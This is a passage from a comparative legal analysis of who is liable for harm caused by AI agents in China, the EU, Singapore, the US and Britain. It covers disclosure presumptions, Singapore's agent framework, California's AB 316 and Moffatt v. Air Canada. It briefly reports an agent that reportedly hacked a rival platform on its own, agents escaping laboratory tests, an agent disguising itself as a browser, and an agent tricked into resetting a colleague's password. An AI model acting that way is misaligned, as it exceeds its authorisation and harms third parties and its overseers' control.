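If a remote agent opens the wrong valve in an EU factory and burns a worker, the worker's lawyer doesn't have to argue, as in China, about whether the agent is a product. The worker must still prove a defect, harm and causation, but the directive makes this easier in four ways:

1. Once the worker has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
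2. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. Once the worker has shown a defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is typical of that defect.
4. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the worker need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

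The company can rebut all these presumptions, but if it says nothing about how its agent chose the valve, it will probably lose.

The postponement of the AI Act weakens the second rule for now. According to the directive's recitals, a product that lacks a legally required logging function breaks a safety rule, but the AI Act won't require one for high-risk agents until December 2027 at the earliest. A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but a company that isn't required to keep logs may have none.

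### The cartridges in Europe

If the office were in Lyon or Munich, the employer could not use the directive to recover the cost of the nine surplus boxes, because the employer is a company and only natural persons can claim. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, so a person whose agent bought a hundred cartridges for home use could not recover the cost either.

The employer would have to rely on national law, which varies. In Germany, a provider that breaks its contract must normally show that it was not responsible for the breach (section 280 of the Civil Code). German tort law generally doesn't protect companies against purely financial loss from carelessness, but French tort law can. The employer's best claim is therefore probably under its contract with the provider, as in China, though the contract may limit what the employer can recover. Some companies already leave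 such losses with the customer, including the bank JPMorgan, whose clients bear the losses that their AI agents cause, according to ActuIA.

The employer might also dispute the purchase itself. Reed and colleagues point to a rule in the UN's model law on automated contracting, which makes the user responsible for a transaction unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. A careful supplier might question ten separate orders for the same item within seconds. However, the model law is not binding until a country adopts it.

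Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose controlling such purchases in advance, through a "traffic light" system that authorises an agent's tasks according to their risk and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. The proposal resembles the Agent Policy's three classes of decision, but the list would be binding. The proposal might not have stopped the cartridge agent, because buying stationery would probably get a green light.

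### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused what the AI did. Both individuals and companies could have used these rules to claim for any loss that national law covers. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

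The proposal would have helped the employer only a little. The employer would still have had to prove that the provider was careless, and the disclosure rules would have applied only if the purchasing agent was high-risk.

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with agents, and discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Some of the debate concerns harm that agents cause during testing, before anyone sells them. The Product Liability Directive may not cover this harm, since it applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, and an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test may not meet either condition.

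### China and the EU compared

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to regulators | Mainly the provider of a public service; companies that use agents internally have cybersecurity and data duties | Model providers now; system providers and deployers mainly from December 2027, if the agent is high-risk |
| An agent wastes a company's money | The company proves fault in tort, or a breach of contract | National law decides; the directive doesn't apply |
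| A remote agent injures a worker | The worker proves fault, or a defect if the court treats the agent as a product | The worker proves a defect, with help from disclosure and presumptions |
| An agent leaks personal data | The company must show that it was not at fault | The same, under the EU's data protection law |

China has done more than the EU to identify the company behind an agent, through filing and its new identity codes. The EU's public database will list mainly high-risk systems, and the AI Act doesn't give individual agents a code. People injured by software are better protected in the EU, where they don't have to show that anyone was careless. Neither approach does much for an employer whose agent leaves it with ninety spare cartridges, since the employer already knows who sold it the agent and nobody was hurt.

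## Singapore, the United States and Britain: guidance and existing law

Singapore, the United States and Britain have no national AI law as broad as the EU's. Singapore has written detailed guidance for companies that use agents. American and British courts mostly apply older law on contracts, negligence and defective products, although California has added a short rule about autonomous AI.

### Singapore's advice to companies

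Singapore launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026, more than three months before China's Agent Policy. The digital ministry, MDDI, presented it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, issued a revised version in May after more than 60 companies commented. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, including one that builds an agent only for its own staff. Its four parts cover limiting risks, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities.

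IMDA asks companies to first decide whether a task suits an agent by considering what the agent can change, how freely it plans its own steps and whether anyone can undo the result. Dayos, a software company in Singapore, used similar questions to sort the requests that reach its IT helpdesk. Its agent handles about 60% of them alone, including password resets. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval before acting. It doesn't handle the rest, which include security changes.

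These tiers resemble the three classes of decision in the Agent Policy, but Dayos also tested for reversibility, and item 6 includes no such test. Applying the test still takes careful thought. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if someone tricks the agent into resetting a colleague's password and reads the colleague's email, a second reset can't undo the disclosure.

Like the Chinese writers who discussed guardrails, IMDA prefers limits outside the agent, such as a blocked tool, to instructions that the agent may bypass or forget. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, applies this advice to its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and records the ones it blocks. The cartridge agent had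 no such limit on its total, and a record of the refused payments would also have helped the employer.

IMDA also wants each agent to have its own verifiable identity, tied to a user, a department or a supervising agent. The company should record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person, and users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. These records could lead an investigator to someone inside the company, while China's identity codes lead to the company itself. If an agent's identity is tied only to a supervising agent, the investigator has to trace the links from that supervising agent to a person.

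### When a person has to approve

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and it counts payments as irreversible. Approval may also be necessary when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database it doesn't need. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

To reduce the risk that people approve one request after another without thinking, IMDA advises companies to keep requests short, explain the risk, and ask for written reasons before someone approves a high-risk action. It also advises them to measure how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Response times would reveal, for example, a worker who approves ten payments in eleven seconds. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, since it can also mean that the agent's proposals are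 good.

Software can watch for problems at the same time. IMDA suggests an alert when an agent calls the same tool too often within a set period, which would suit a case like the ten payments. If the person who should approve an action can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

One of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a type of command can last for a whole project. The command permission resembles the blanket permissions that cause trouble elsewhere, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. IMDA's example is more specific about approvals than the Agent Policy is.

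Under the part on users, companies should explain what an agent can do, how it uses data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Companies may also tell users to check all the information an agent provides, which could expose users to blame, much as the final say in item 6 might.

### What force the framework has

Compliance with Singapore's agentic AI framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework doesn't give an injured person a new claim, so they must rely on Singapore's general law to hold an organisation accountable.

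The general law on contracts is fairly developed. Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act lets software form a contract without a person reviewing the contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the country's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the trading platform. The platform cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The court reasoned that a program following fixed rules has no knowledge of its own, so it looked at what the programmer had known. He hadn't known of any mistake, and the platform lost.

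An employer in Singapore would therefore struggle to undo the cartridge purchase, because it would have to show that the supplier knew, or in some circumstances should have known, of the mistake. If a web shop accepted all ten orders automatically, its programmer can hardly have known about them. The judges were dealing with predictable software, though, and might reason differently about an agent that chooses its own steps.

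### American contracts made by software

Long before current AI agents appeared, American law had a term for software that makes contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. A federal statute from 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

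The uniform act's drafters expected programs to improve, and suggested in their official comment that courts could interpret "electronic agent" more broadly if software became able to act autonomously. An agent's orders would therefore normally bind an American office, as they would a Chinese one under the E-Commerce Law.

The office would probably find the purchase harder to undo in the United States than in China. The uniform act lets an individual cancel after making an error with someone else's electronic agent, if the software gave no chance to correct it. This helps a person who types 100 instead of 10 in a web shop, but here the office's own software made the error. The general law of mistake offers less relief when only one side was mistaken. Courts usually require that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.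 Ten identical orders within seconds might give a human seller reason to ask whether they were a mistake. A court could also decide that an office that lets software buy things unsupervised has accepted the risk of such mistakes.

### Agents inside other companies' websites

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in an American court over Comet, the browser agent that can complete a purchase without asking the user again. The suit raised the same question as ByteDance's phone assistant, which is whether a user's permission is enough when an agent enters another company's service. Comet used customers' Amazon accounts with their permission, but Amazon objected that it had told Perplexity to stop and that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

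Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar California statute. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Amazon would probably succeed because Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. A federal appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supports Amazon. The appeals court held that a company broke the anti-hacking law when it kept entering Facebook accounts, with the users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. This is close to the "dual authorisation" that some Chinese courts require. But in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court found that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably doesn't break that law. An agent that reads a public price list is therefore legally safer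 than one that logs in against the shop's wishes.

Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant to protect. But Amazon also has some of the same fair reasons to object as the Chinese banks and payment firms that resisted ByteDance's assistant.

Federal standards could make disguised agents less common. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for agents. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how companies should identify agents, control their permissions and link their actions to people. The centre wants to adapt existing standards for logging in and granting access, whereas China's registrars issue new identity codes. NIST's standards would be voluntary, like the Chinese one.

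### Carelessness and defects under American state law

In the United States, a person harmed by an AI agent usually has to sue under state law. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a negligence claim in California requires that the defendant had a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. A company can therefore be liable if it deployed or supervised its AI without reasonable care. This is a fault test, like the general rule in China's Court Opinion.

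The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warns that courts may struggle to establish fault when neither the developer nor the deployer could foresee what a system did. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may still see unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and take it as evidence of poor safeguards. He advises companies to document their risk controls, including for cases where an agent exceeds its limits.

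State law also imposes strict liability when a defective product injures someone, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in which claimants accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT unreasonably dangerous, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

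These lawsuits are about conversations, but they also matter for agents. If a chatbot counts as a product, it will be difficult to argue that an agent with a chatbot's model and a payment account does not. The employer with ninety spare cartridges would still gain little from that, because American courts generally don't allow product or negligence claims for purely financial losses of this kind. Its best claim would again be under its contract with the provider.

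### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law's wording covers the model developer, the agent's provider and the employer in the cartridge example.

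The rule changes less than it seems to. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI. Legislators then added a paragraph that preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that the injured person must still prove every part of the claim. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow.

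A provider that let its agent split payments can't defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Both arguments may rest on the same facts, but the second leads to a more useful debate about what the provider tested and what it knew of similar incidents.

The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the banned defence. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, didn't want to wait decades for courts to reject it. A letter urging the governor to sign the bill compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't blame the dog for a bite (University of San Diego, 2025). The comparison is imperfect, because California makes a dog's owner liable for a bite even if the owner was careful, whereas a person hurt by an agent still has to prove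 carelessness or a defect.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes her law as a "simple but powerful guardrail". It may be most useful in cases like one that Reed and colleagues cite from The Times of July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly hacked a rival platform by itself. If the platform sued in California, OpenAI could not argue in its defence that the agent had acted by itself. Some US senators want to go further and make the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

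California's governor has also signed a law against letting AI alone discipline or dismiss workers (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). If an employer relies mainly on an automated system, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). China's Personal Information Protection Law restricts decisions made "solely" by a program but doesn't specify what a human must add. California's word "corroborate" at least suggests that a manager must look at some evidence before approving a dismissal.

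### Air Canada's chatbot

The Senate committee's example of a company trying to blame its AI came from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to request it before the flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including tribunal fees.

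The airline argued, in the tribunal's paraphrase, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot.

The two decisions are consistent, although Moffatt won and Liang, the claimant in Hangzhou, lost. Neither treated the chatbot as a legal person. Liang's claim to 100,000 yuan therefore failed, because no legal person had promised him the money. For the same reason, Air Canada could not shift responsibility to its chatbot.

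Moffatt's claim also didn't depend on a binding promise. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given him false information and he had reasonably relied on it. That is quite close to the fault test in Hangzhou, so the different results come mostly from the facts:

- **The chatbot's job.** Air Canada used its chatbot to answer customers' questions about its own fares. Liang asked a general chatbot about a college unconnected with the company.
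- **Care.** Air Canada didn't show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the chatbot accurate. The Chinese company had displayed warnings and used common methods of reducing errors.
- **Loss.** Moffatt could show how much extra he had paid for his flights, while Liang could not prove that the false information had cost him anything.

The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should trust one part of the airline's website more than another. A Chinese judge could accept that reasoning for a business's own customer-service agent, although the Hangzhou court's caution about purely financial losses would still be an obstacle. The Canadian decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada.

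### Britain's law reformers

In July 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI. It described how autonomous systems could leave nobody liable for a harm, for example because a claimant can't prove what caused it or what anyone knew. The commission made no proposals, but it raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality. Such a system might have no money to pay compensation, which is also a weakness of the Chinese proposal for an "electronic legal person".

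The commission has separately begun to review product liability. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it is uncertain how far the act covers software that isn't part of a physical object. A worker burned by a remote agent could therefore face the same dispute as a worker in China about whether the agent is a product.

In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers led by a senior judge, published a draft statement on liability for harm from AI. The taskforce argued that English law can already handle most cases. In its view, AI has no legal personality and can't be liable itself, so courts should apply ordinary rules such as negligence to the people and companies involved. The draft gives lawyers a common starting point but doesn't bind judges.

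Parliament has been more decisive about cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed a Law Commission project, makes an authorised company answerable for how a self-driving car behaves. This is workable because officials must approve such a car before it drives itself, and the approval names the company, whereas nobody has to approve a purchasing agent before it buys anything. A regulator with the power to approve cars can also act quickly. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways with immediate effect, according to Lansing's *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (2026).

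### British firms that let AI decide

Financial firms in Britain also need approval to operate. Suppose a bank lets an agent move customers' savings to whichever account pays the most interest, and the agent puts a customer's house deposit into an account she can't withdraw from for a year. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can hold the bank responsible even though no employee chose to do this.

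Reed and colleagues explain that the FCA's rules require firms to achieve certain results, such as treating customers properly. In theory, the reason for a failure doesn't matter. Certain senior managers are also personally responsible for their part of the business, but the regulator can normally punish a manager for the firm's breach only if it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. A bank can't satisfy these rules by naming its AI agent as the manager in charge.

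The duty is less strict in practice. A firm that follows official guidance may only have to correct the problem, and regulators find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for one failure in a well-run system. Reed and colleagues conclude that the standard is really "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute duty. The FCA had suggested it was unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as an excuse. But its 2026 Mills Review, on AI in retail finance, recognised that regulators may be unable to identify a responsible person, and left the problem to future reform of liability law.

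Data protection authorities have been firmer. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to use the system and act on its results. British data protection law comes from the same European rules, so the British regulator could reason in the same way. Under amendments passed in 2025, people in Britain can also contest significant, solely automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

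Reed and colleagues point out that judging firms by what they knew can discourage them from monitoring their agents. A bank that monitors its agent closely collects evidence of its own failures, while one that hardly looks can plead ignorance. Regulators could weaken this incentive by treating missing records as a failure in themselves. Reed and colleagues also argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards isn't enough, and they want technical limits on what it may do. For instance, the bank could prevent its agent from using any account with a withdrawal penalty.

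If many banks use agents built on similar models, the agents may all make the same move at once and disturb the market without any agreement between them. No single bank can remove this risk. A parliamentary committee has called for stress tests designed for AI, and Reed and colleagues expect the government to bring major AI suppliers under closer financial supervision.

The customer with the locked deposit has a fairly easy remedy. She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and can order the bank to compensate her. She doesn't have to explain how the agent works or prove which employee was careless. Small businesses can use the service too, but only against financial firms, so an office couldn't use the service to complain about the company that sold it a purchasing agent.

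### The five systems compared

| | China | European Union | Singapore | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules specific to agents** | National policy and identity standard | No separate category; the AI Act covers agents as AI systems | Detailed framework for organisations | State rules on contracts made by "electronic agents"; federal standards in preparation | No general rules; regulators are still studying the subject |
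| **Who answers** | Providers to regulators; in court, usually whoever was at fault | Model providers, system providers and deployers; makers of defective products | Mainly the organisation that deploys the agent | Developers, providers or users, depending on state law | Regulated firms and their senior managers; otherwise usually whoever was at fault |
| **Standard of liability** | Fault; presumed fault for personal data; no-fault for defective products | No-fault for defects that cause injury or certain other losses; national law for the rest | Ordinary contract and negligence law | Negligence or strict product liability, depending on the state and the claim | Negligence; no-fault for defective products, with doubts about software |
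| **Required records** | Network logs for at least six months | Automatic logs for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No general duty for agents; the framework recommends logs that nobody can delete | No general duty for agents | No general duty for agents; financial firms must keep business records |
| **Legal force** | Policy and identity standard not binding; statutes and older AI rules binding | Binding, with many duties postponed | Framework voluntary; general law binding | State law binding; federal agent standards voluntary | General law and financial rules binding; Law Commission paper only raises questions |
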